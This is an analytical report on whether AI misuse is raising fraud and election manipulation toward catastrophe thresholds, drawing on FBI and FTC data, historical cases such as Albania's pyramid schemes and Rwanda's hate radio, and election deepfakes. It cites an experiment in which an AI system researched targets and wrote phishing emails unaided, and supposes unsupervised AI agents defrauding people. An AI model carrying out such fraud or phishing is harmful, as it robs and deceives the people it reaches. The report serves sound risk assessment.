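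The last component is defence. Market researchers estimate that the world spends between $155 billion and $244 billion on security products and services. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and count only half of it, because they assume the other half pays for repairs already included in the business figure.

That makes $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for defence. The method relies so heavily on judgement that a 90 per cent interval couldn't justifiably be much narrower than $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total also leaves out stolen trade secrets, revenue lost while systems are down, damage to national security, and intrusions that firms can't report because they haven't found them. One Chinese state hacking campaign, Volt Typhoon, went unnoticed in some American networks for five years.

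Estimates of revenue from forced scam work offer a partial check on the figure for individuals. Gangs in Southeast Asia hold trafficked workers in compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. The United Nations estimates that the criminal networks behind this take between $27.4 billion and $36.5 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues guess at a range of $35 billion to $111 billion for such work worldwide, based on the quotas and ransoms that former workers describe. Fraud has many other sources, so these sums are compatible with $200 billion but hardly confirm it.

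### What Americans report losing

The best official figures come from the United States, where the latest full year of data is 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, according to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Adding the two totals would count some reports twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre.

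| Year | Reported to the FBI | Change from previous year | Reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | About $3 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | More than $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | Nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | More than $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $15.9 billion |

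Investment scams are the largest category in both sets of figures, accounting for $8.6 billion of the FBI's total and about half of the FTC's. Typically, a stranger befriends the victim online, recommends a trading site and shows them fake profits until they try to withdraw the money. Business email compromise is second in the FBI's list, at $3 billion. In this scam, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and gets a firm to send a payment to the wrong account.

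In 2025 the FBI received about 17 per cent more complaints than in 2024, and the average loss rose by about 7 per cent. In 2024, by contrast, the number of fraud reports to the FTC stayed level, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Over the longer term, the FTC attributes the growth in losses largely to a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more. Average losses could be rising because swindlers have become more persuasive, or only because they are targeting people with larger savings.

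Estimates of total US fraud losses are much higher than the reported figure, and they disagree. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, scaled up FBI data to estimate losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The FTC estimates that consumer fraud of all kinds could have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Its estimate for people over 60 that year ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion reported, according to FOX 13 News' *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*.

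The ranges are wide because they depend on the share of victims who complain, and estimates of that share vary widely. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites one estimate that 15 per cent of victims complain and another that about 5 per cent do. Using the lower figure triples the estimated total. Bagdoyan also told Congress that the government has no overall estimate of scam losses and no common definition of a scam. The FBI's complaint form has no checkbox for scams.

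If the Federation is right about the United States, and the rest of the world loses in proportion to its output, losses from online crime exceed $560 billion a year, excluding the costs of repairs and defence. So $500 billion may be too low for 2025. Getting near the trillions that some security companies advertise would still take an extreme assumption.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Reported losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so chatbots did not drive that growth. Cryptocurrency is one likely cause, since it lets victims send their savings abroad in minutes, and more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved it. Social media is another. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026).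 AI may also have played a growing part since 2023, but the rise in fraud is not in itself evidence that it did.

More direct evidence comes from complaints in which the victim mentioned AI, which the FBI breaks down by type of crime.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
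| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family distress | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Scams that clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency, probably the best-known kind of AI fraud, accounted for just over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,000. Most AI-related losses came from investment fraud, in which criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once and fake celebrity videos to endorse the scheme. The victims are often old. People over 60 filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost an average of about $112,000 each.

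The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved, so the true share is probably higher than 7.3 per cent. But a victim might mention AI because the swindler was selling a worthless "AI trading" program, a fraud that doesn't require AI.

Total losses reported to the FBI grew by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. AI-related complaints could explain at most about a fifth of that increase, and that assumes that all $893 million in reported losses was new that year and that none of those victims would have lost money without AI. Both assumptions are far too generous. However, this upper limit doesn't account for fraud in which victims failed to notice the use of AI.

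What AI adds is easier to isolate in experiments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent 101 participants phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. The rate was 54 per cent for emails that human experts tailored to each recipient, and the same when an AI system researched the recipient and wrote the message without human help.

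So the AI was no more persuasive than a skilled swindler. But it makes personalized messages cheaper, so a gang that could afford to write personally to a hundred people can now write to a hundred thousand. That could greatly help gangs that used to send everyone the same message, but it would help the scam compounds much less, because they already have people to write the messages. Click rates also don't measure how much money victims lose. Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI averaged only about $1,100 each, although a stolen password can lead to a larger loss that the FBI lists under another crime.

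In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated senior colleagues. That is nearly as much as American businesses reported losing to AI-assisted email compromise in all of 2025. The case proves that the technique can work, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of hacking attack rather than fraud. It estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. None of these figures measures harm that AI has already caused. Nine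 human experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Comparing the total with the thresholds

The table shows how much AI would have to increase cybercrime, in percent, to reach each threshold. It covers the central estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues and both ends of their interval.

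| Yearly harm added by AI | If the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (California's SB 53) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion (survey by Saeri and colleagues) | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $200 billion (lowest reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions") | 200% | 40% | 20% |

Whatever the baseline, $1 billion is a very small increase. California uses that figure as a threshold, as does the AI company xAI in its August 2025 risk framework. AI-related losses reported to the FBI are about a tenth below it, and they cover only American victims who filed complaints and knew that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America's adjusted figure for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion. If six developers' models had contributed equally to that fraud, each developer's share would be more than $1 billion.

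Diffuse fraud is therefore already large enough to meet the dollar figure in SB 53, which requires only that a model contributed materially to the harm. The single-incident clause excludes it, because the AI-related losses were spread across thousands of separate complaints, and even the Arup fraud was only a fortieth of the threshold. Without the clause, the law would still not cover scams that a swindler closely supervises, but a thousand unsupervised AI agents that each defrauded people of $1 million would together reach the threshold. Under the current law, they would reach it only if a court counted the thousand frauds as one incident.

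The evidence for $100 billion is much weaker. The 20 per cent in the table is a share of the whole $500 billion, which includes what firms spend on security. If only money stolen from victims counts as added harm, AI would have to account for 36 per cent of about $275 billion. If half the victims of AI-assisted fraud would have lost their money to ordinary fraud anyway, AI would have to be involved in almost three-quarters of all the money stolen worldwide. The American share, based on complaints to the FBI, is 4 per cent.

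Applying that 4 per cent to fraud losses worldwide gives about $12 billion if AI caused all the losses it was involved in, and $6 billion if it caused half. This is a rough estimate. The true figure could be several times larger if most victims don't notice the AI, and close to zero if fraudsters mainly use it to commit fraud they would have committed anyway. On present evidence, AI probably adds several billion dollars a year to fraud losses. An increase of $100 billion a year is possible but unproven.

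It would be hard to tell if that changed. If AI raised cybercrime by 20 per cent over three or four years, that would add 5 or 6 per cent a year, while losses reported to the FBI have grown by 21 to 64 per cent a year since 2020. An increase that small would not be visible in the totals, so harm from AI could pass the $100 billion threshold without anyone being able to show it. Companies and police also use AI for defence, and the harm AI caused cannot be separated from the harm it prevented using totals alone.

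Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, what criminals say about AI on their forums, and how many people fraud gangs employ. They also suggest a standing panel of experts to weigh these signs, which won't always be easy to interpret. For example, gangs will need fewer workers in scam compounds if AI replaces them, but may traffic more people if AI makes each worker more profitable.

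Even if AI did add $100 billion a year to fraud losses, most of that would at first be a transfer from victims to criminals. The transfer would still do harm. A retired person who loses $112,000 has no working years left to earn it back, and the gang that takes it may use it to buy more workers or bribe the police.

As a share of world output, though, $100 billion is only about a tenth of one per cent. The world economy, growing at 3 per cent a year, adds that much in eleven days. The pandemic shrank world output by about 3 per cent in 2020, which at today's output would be a loss about thirty times as large as $100 billion. For cybercrime to cause a loss that large every year, AI would have to make it about seven times as costly as it is now. The losses might fall unevenly, however. If most of the $100 billion came from a single country with an output of $400 billion, that country would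 lose up to a quarter of its income.

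## Has mass fraud or mass propaganda led to catastrophe before?

Albania in 1997 is the clearest case of mass fraud that ended in mass death. The American mortgage crisis and the Rwandan genocide are harder to interpret, because fraud and propaganda were only some of the causes. None of these cases involved AI, but they show the conditions under which large-scale deception has done more harm than the sum of its victims' losses.

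### Albania's pyramid schemes

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. It looks sound as long as new money comes in faster than payments fall due, and it fails soon after the new money slows down. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) describes how such schemes drew in a large part of the country's population. Jarvis was an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had at first mistaken some of the schemes for useful informal lenders.

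Albania came out of communism in 1991 desperately poor, and most of its people had no experience of markets. A payment between two state banks could take more than 15 days, so people distrusted the banks and kept much of their savings in cash. Several companies offered to borrow that cash at 4 or 5 per cent a month. The largest, VEFA, owned supermarkets and a television station, and many Albanians believed that such companies also smuggled goods into Yugoslavia, then under UN sanctions. The sanctions ended in December 1995. A month later the companies raised their rates to 6 per cent, and then new schemes with no real business started a bidding war. By November 1996, one of them, Xhafferi, was promising to triple its depositors' money in three months.

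Xhafferi promised to treble investors' money every three months, which would multiply it 81-fold in a year. It owed about $300 million when it collapsed. If it had kept its promise for another year and nobody had withdrawn anything, it would have owed $24 billion, or nine times Albania's annual output. People sold their homes to invest, and farmers drove so many animals to market that one resident said Tirana smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse.

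By then the schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of the country's output. Jarvis also gives a later count, based on auditors' and administrators' reports, of $1.7 billion, or 64 per cent of output. That count includes 1.7 million depositors, equal to 51 per cent of the population, although people who invested in two schemes are counted twice.

On 19 November a scheme called Sude stopped paying. In January 1997 a much larger one, Gjallica, went bankrupt, and riots broke out in Vlore, the southern city where it was based. The riots spread as the other schemes failed. Most of the army and police deserted, crowds looted almost a million weapons, and in March the government resigned. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

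That death toll is forty times the casualty figure in California's SB 53 and about the lowest number that OpenAI's "thousands" could mean. It is far below the million deaths in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but Albania had only 3.3 million people. At the same death rate, about 5 million people would die worldwide.

The lost money alone does not explain the deaths. Jarvis finds that the schemes' direct effects on the economy were limited. Output fell by 7 per cent in 1997, partly because of the disorder, and grew by 8 per cent the next year. Most of the deposits seem to have come from Albanians abroad or from foreign banknotes that people kept at home, so the schemes did not drain the banks.

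Politics probably did more to turn the losses into a revolt. In May 1996 the ruling party won an election that many Albanians thought it had rigged, and several of the schemes had given money to its campaign. The central bank's governor pressed for action, but the chief prosecutor would not investigate. In November, when the first scheme was already failing, the prime minister accepted a medal from VEFA. Depositors who lost everything had good reason to blame the state. If people had trusted the government, it might have faced lawsuits and angry crowds instead of a civil war, though one case can't prove that.

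The Albanian schemes are also an imperfect example of diffuse misuse, because they had over a million victims but few culprits. The authorities eventually put just 17 companies into administration, and someone could have stopped them at the source. When the government froze the bank accounts of two schemes in January 1997, it recovered $250 million, about half of what those two owed.

### Mortgage fraud and the crisis of 2008

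The false statements behind American mortgages were far more numerous and came from many more people. During the boom, a lender typically made a loan and sold it to an investment bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold investors a claim on the repayments. Rating agencies gave about 85 per cent of the resulting securities the top grade, AAA. Between 2003 and 2007, the pools without a government guarantee grew from $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

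*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021) reviews research on how much of the mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis was fraudulent. In one study, 48.8 per cent of the loans pooled into securities had an inflated valuation, a hidden second mortgage, or a false claim that the buyer would live in the house. That figure excludes invented incomes. Most of these lies were small, and a borrower who told one might still repay in full. But the banks lied too. They paid outside firms to check the loans and knowingly put many that failed into the pools. They have since paid at least $137 billion in legal settlements.

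The losses were so damaging because they came together. Banks repackaged the riskier slices of the pools into new securities, and the rating agencies modeled those slices as almost independent, with an average correlation of about 0.01. Suppose a fund holds 100 securities, each with a one in ten chance of defaulting in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 in the same year is below one in a thousand. Now suppose instead that about 5 default in nine years out of ten, but 55 default in the tenth, when house prices fall. The average is still 10 a year, but the chance of more than 20 defaults in a year is now about one in ten, over a hundred times higher.

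House prices fell, and from the summer of 2007 the rating agencies downgraded many of the mortgage securities. AAA securities issued in 2007 lost 75 per cent of their price. Banks had kept many of them, and the losses spread through the financial system.

Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on fraud. In *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), a summary from his own university, UT Austin, Griffin says that many academics think fraud was not of major economic importance. His best evidence against them is that house prices, by his figures, fell by 32.5 per cent in postal districts with a lot of mortgage fraud and by 5.4 per cent in districts with little. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows the same pattern between 2007 and 2010, with prices falling by an average of 44.6 per cent in Californian districts where more than 15 per cent of loans were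 fraudulent. Griffin argues that dishonest lenders gave mortgages to people who could not afford them, the extra buyers pushed prices up, and prices crashed when the lending stopped.

Rising house prices could also have led to the fraud, rather than the fraud driving up prices. When prices are rising fast, lying on a mortgage form is fairly safe, because a borrower who can't pay can sell at a profit. Griffin concedes that most of the studies lack a strong way to separate cause from coincidence. He also discloses that he owns a firm that advises on mortgage fraud cases, including for the US Department of Justice, and another that is a party to lawsuits against banks.

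Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers and investors made reasonable decisions based on a mistaken belief about house prices, and reject the story that insiders deceived everyone else. *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?*, in The New Republic, describes an analysis that supports this view. It finds that if the more creditworthy borrowers of 2002 had bought their homes in 2005 instead, far more of them, including many honest borrowers, would have lost those homes when prices fell.

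This doesn't refute Griffin, who thinks that fraudulent credit helped to drive prices up. Optimism may have made lying easy while the lies kept the boom going. In that case, fraud was one of several causes, and nobody has measured its share. The crisis cost trillions of dollars, so if fraud caused even a tenth of that, the damage would be hundreds of billions, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. Of the historical cases, this is the best evidence that many small deceptions can contribute to a catastrophe, and they did so through a market that tied them all to house prices.

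### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized control of the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. An international court later convicted the station's founders, and many writers have treated it as a main cause of the genocide.

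A simple comparison of places with and without the station would be misleading, because its backers may have put the transmitters where hatred was already strongest. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, gets round this problem by using Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same district, at the same height and distance from a transmitter, may differ only in that a hilltop blocks the signal to one of them. He calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence there. In simplified form, his equation is:

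log(people prosecuted) = β × share of the village with reception + controls

The controls include distance, altitude and district. He estimates β at about 0.5, which implies that full reception raised participation by about 65 per cent compared with none (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). Most villages had poor reception, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station.

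The figure for the organised militias is 29 per cent, and most of that came from spillover into neighbouring villages, probably because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts recruited others. Militia violence hardly changed at low levels of reception but rose sharply above a critical level, much as a tipping-point model would predict, although the margins of error are wide. Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio.

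If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 of them. Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus doubts that radio was a main cause of the Rwandan genocide. The station probably could not reach large parts of the country where people were killing. Most of the killing happened in April, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. That record is thin, however, as only four of the 34 surviving transcripts definitely come from the first month. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. Of those who answered the question, 85 per cent said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

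Straus's paper condenses an article from 2007, so it disputes the popular belief that radio drove the genocide, not the later estimate of 10 per cent. The two accounts overlap. In the survey, 15 per cent said that radio had led them to take part, and Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain how violence spread from village to village. Straus held to his view in a later book chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), which allows for "some marginal and conditional effects". Even if a tenth of the participants in a genocide is a marginal share, it is still a very large number of people.

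Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, disputes the estimate itself. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, argues that reception in a village is a poor guide to who was listening. Rural Africans often carried radios to work in the fields or gathered where the signal was good, and one militiaman listened to RTLM on his roof and then told his neighbours what it had said. But if people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would tend to understate any effect. Danning also found that adding reception to the model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages left out of the calculation. This is a stronger objection, although a modest effect could easily be obscured by all the other reasons why people joined in.

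RTLM is a poor model for a flood of AI fakes. It was a single radio station backed by the Rwandan government, and it told listeners they could kill their neighbours and take their property without punishment. Ten thousand anonymous accounts cannot credibly promise that, but they are harder to silence than one station. The US Defense Department estimated that jamming RTLM would cost about $4 million, and the US government decided against it, partly out of respect for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty.

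### Scam compounds and the states that host them

Fraud can also damage the countries where the swindlers work. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which host many of Southeast Asia's scam compounds, have a combined annual output of roughly $130 billion. If the gangs made all of their estimated $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year there, it would equal 20 to 30 per cent of that output. The true share is lower, because other countries have compounds too and much of the money goes abroad. But a gang can spend a small part of its money locally and still offer the police more for their loyalty than the government pays them.

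Doyle and Moschetta of the World Economic Forum warn in *Tracking the unseen* that cybercrime's revenues create "an ongoing risk of state capture" in some countries, meaning that criminals could control what the state does. The source they name is Amnesty International's 2025 report on slavery and torture in Cambodia's compounds, which accuses the government of letting the abuse flourish. That is serious evidence that officials tolerate the compounds, but they may do so because they have taken bribes, fear the owners or don't care, and only the first is capture. The evidence of capture is stronger for Albania, where the campaign contributions were public knowledge.

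The gangs also strain relations between neighbouring countries. Doyle and Moschetta cite Thailand's disputes with Cambodia and with Myanmar, where Thailand cut off electricity to scam sites in 2025.

The gangs also imprison and torture their own workers. Serious injuries count towards California's casualty threshold, and the workers' injuries could well exceed it in total. But they happen one by one, in many buildings and over many years, so the single-incident clause would exclude them.

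### What turned deception into collapse

The three disasters had some conditions in common.

| Case | What people were exposed to together | Who failed to stop it | What set off the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | A few schemes that owed half of national output or more | A government that took the schemes' money | One scheme stopped paying |
| US mortgages | Securities that depended on house prices | Banks and rating agencies that profited from the sales | House prices fell |
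| Rwanda | One radio station | A government that was organising the killing | The president's assassination during a civil war |

In each case, the people who should have raised the alarm gained from keeping quiet or were the culprits themselves. This is worse than ordinary weakness, because a prosecutor who protects swindlers will refuse help that an underfunded police force could ask for.

Such a list covers only disasters and leaves out societies that absorbed a mass fraud and carried on. Jarvis mentions two cases from the same decade as Albania's. MMM, a pyramid scheme that claimed to invest in privatisation bonds, rose and fell in Russia in 1994. Caritas, in Romania, had the support of a mayor who led one of the governing parties. Both schemes took people's savings, but neither one's failure brought down the state. In the United States in the 1980s, developers and bankers looted savings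 banks through reckless property loans. The property market crashed, many of the banks failed, and more than 1,700 bankers went to prison, according to Griffin. The country had a common asset, poor supervision and a trigger, but the expensive banking crisis that followed did not cause order to collapse.

Some cases of propaganda have also been forgotten. Danning cites a study which found that residents of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio voted more for extreme nationalist parties, a real effect but far less severe than a massacre. Another study in the same review found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one.

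So the conditions in the table may be necessary for a collapse, but they are not sufficient. Albania stands out mainly for the size of its pyramid schemes, since Jarvis knew of no others as large relative to their economy. Nobody has a full list of mass frauds, so we can't work out how often they end in disaster, and the best-known cases are famous partly because they ended badly.

Victims of AI-assisted fraud mostly don't share a common exposure, as investors in Albania's schemes did. A voice-cloning scam takes one person's money, and that person usually finds out within days. No debt builds up unseen, and one victim's loss doesn't make the next victim's savings worthless. The amounts are also far smaller relative to the economy. Doyle and Moschetta cite an estimate that scammers stole $442 billion worldwide in a year, or about 0.4 per cent of world output, while Albania's schemes owed about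 half of national output or more.

Investment scams are the exception, and they account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Their victims see fake balances and feel richer than they are, as Albanians did in the autumn of 1996. These balances are now spread across many fraudulent trading sites, which fail at different times. The risk would be much greater if one site grew to hold a large share of a country's savings and used chatbots to recruit depositors and reassure doubters.

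AI also makes it easier for scammers to reach the countries where that could happen. Doyle and Moschetta note that criminals used to concentrate on widely spoken languages such as English, Mandarin and Spanish, but generative AI now lets them run convincing scams in places where the old methods had failed. Some of those places are small and poor, with banks and courts more like Albania's in 1996 than like America's.

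Fakes are better suited to triggering a collapse than to creating the conditions for one. A forged recording of a central banker could start a run on a bank that was already in trouble. An AI-assisted repeat of Albania would most likely begin with one very large investment scheme in one small country, with officials among its backers. Its collapse could kill thousands of people there, and the scheme could still be too small to show up in global fraud statistics.

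## Have AI fakes changed the outcome of elections?

Nobody has shown that an AI fake changed the winner of a national election. But journalists and researchers have found AI fakes in many elections since 2023, and a court in one country cancelled a vote over online manipulation.

### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording began circulating on Facebook and Telegram. In it, two voices discussed how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. One sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied that the conversation had taken place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI. The timing made the recording hard to rebut, because Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before an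 election.

Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost by 5 percentage points to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Foreign newspapers wondered whether a deepfake recording had swung the election. The exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, are poor evidence that it did, because pollsters question people who have just voted. Anyone the recording had persuaded to switch to Smer should have been counted as a Smer voter. The polls must have missed Smer's supporters for some other reason.

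The size of Smer's lead also makes it unlikely that the recording decided the election. Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To produce that lead, the recording would have had to move 74,000 people, about one in eight Progressive Slovakia supporters, to Smer in two days. If it only persuaded supporters to stay at home, it would have had to persuade more than one in five. Coming first would not have guaranteed Šimečka the government either. Fico needed two other parties for his majority, and the larger of them, Hlas, could still have chosen Fico if Smer had come second.

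De Nadal and Jančárik's *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) makes a broader case against the popular account, arguing that Slovaks already had little trust in their institutions and that local politicians had been spreading pro-Russian disinformation for years. On this view, the recording confirmed what some voters already believed. It may still have swayed several thousand of them, but that would not have been enough to change the outcome.

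### The elections of 2024

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected to see many AI fakes. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to a PolitiFact review that December. The review concluded, as its title says, that this was *Not the AI election*.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored the elections in Europe. It counted only fakes that had gone viral, and found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Most people who saw the fakes already agreed with them. The institute was more worried about voters who could no longer tell whether genuine material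 was real, and about the abuse that fakes brought on the politicians they depicted.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled from around the world. In 39 of them, they found no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

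In the terms used for fraud, the uplift from AI in these cases was small, because almost anyone who wanted to make such a fake could have afforded to make it without AI. This argument is good for 39 fakes but weaker for 39,000, which would cost nearly $12 million without AI at $300 each. Most troublemakers couldn't afford that, and AI removes most of the expense.

These counts also depend on what people noticed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* compares several attempts to track AI content and reports that four databases held fewer than 100 examples each a few months after the American presidential election. A Purdue University team, whose collection included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500, going back to 2017. None of the collections was close to representative, and all of them would probably miss a fake shared in a private WhatsApp group.

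In the United States, the best-known fake of 2024 was a phone call in Joe Biden's cloned voice, which urged thousands of New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January primary. Biden won by more than 40 points. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, also lists Russian attempts to interfere using AI, and concludes that AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. That is probably right, but it goes further than the evidence. Even when researchers can show that a fake reached few people or that a margin was wide, they can't rule out an effect from thousands of unrecorded fakes.

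### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had polled in single figures a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23 per cent. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court first upheld the result. Then the president published intelligence documents on the campaign, and on 6 December, two days before the second round, the court annulled the whole election.

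The intelligence services described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had suddenly become very active in the last two weeks before the vote. They reported that one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, and that hackers had tried to breach the election's computer systems more than 85,000 times. They compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but published little proof of who was behind it. The judges held that the manipulation and the undeclared money had denied voters a free choice and the other candidates a fair contest.

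Very little of this depended on AI. The judges mentioned it alongside other digital technologies, but no deepfake was central to their case. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts are older than chatbots. TikTok's recommendation system did much of the spreading, but it belongs to the platform, not to the people who abused it. Who was responsible is also less certain than it first seemed. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

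The manipulation may have changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, and TikTok plausibly brought him that many. Without those votes, he might have missed the second round. But the rerun in May 2025 suggests that the demand for such a candidate was real. The authorities had barred Georgescu, and another nationalist, George Simion, won the new first round with about 41 per cent before losing the second to Nicușor Dan.

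The annulment alarmed some people who had no sympathy for Georgescu. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, warned in January 2025 that courts should cancel elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Part of its concern was that manipulation of voters is hard to prove, since there is no equivalent of a recount to check for it.

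### The American midterms of 2026

In 2024, the people making the most prominent fakes were often anonymous or foreign. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many were candidates and their allies, who paid to put the fakes on television.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising, kept a running count of campaign ads that used AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers followed news reports, searched for ads that disclosed the use of AI, and looked for artificial images in the ads they already monitored. They took cost estimates from AdImpact, which tracks ad spending. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to a total published after the vote (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*,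 2026).

| Date of count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | Not given | About $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million |

Spending rose enormously, although the figure for 2024 looks too low. In July 2023, a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president ran an ad in Iowa with an AI copy of Donald Trump's voice, and news reports at the time put the cost at about $1 million. Spending rose to more than 100 times the cost of that ad alone.

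The later figures are also too low, for a different reason. In Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director Michael Franz says that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss less obvious uses of AI. In September, 69 per cent of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, puts the share above 70 per cent in October. The true share is probably higher still, because researchers find some ads by their disclaimers.

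The count of 220 covers ads that campaigns made at least partly with AI, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, so they aren't necessarily all deepfakes. An ad with a real candidate and an artificial crowd could qualify. These ads are also poor examples of diffuse misuse. There were only a few hundred, and sponsors spent an average of more than $600,000 on each, mainly to get it shown. Most of the sponsors are named in public records, and many of the ads were legal.

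Spending on political ads of all kinds had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 per cent of it. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race alone in less than three weeks of September. That is about three-fifths of national spending on AI-made ads for the entire cycle.

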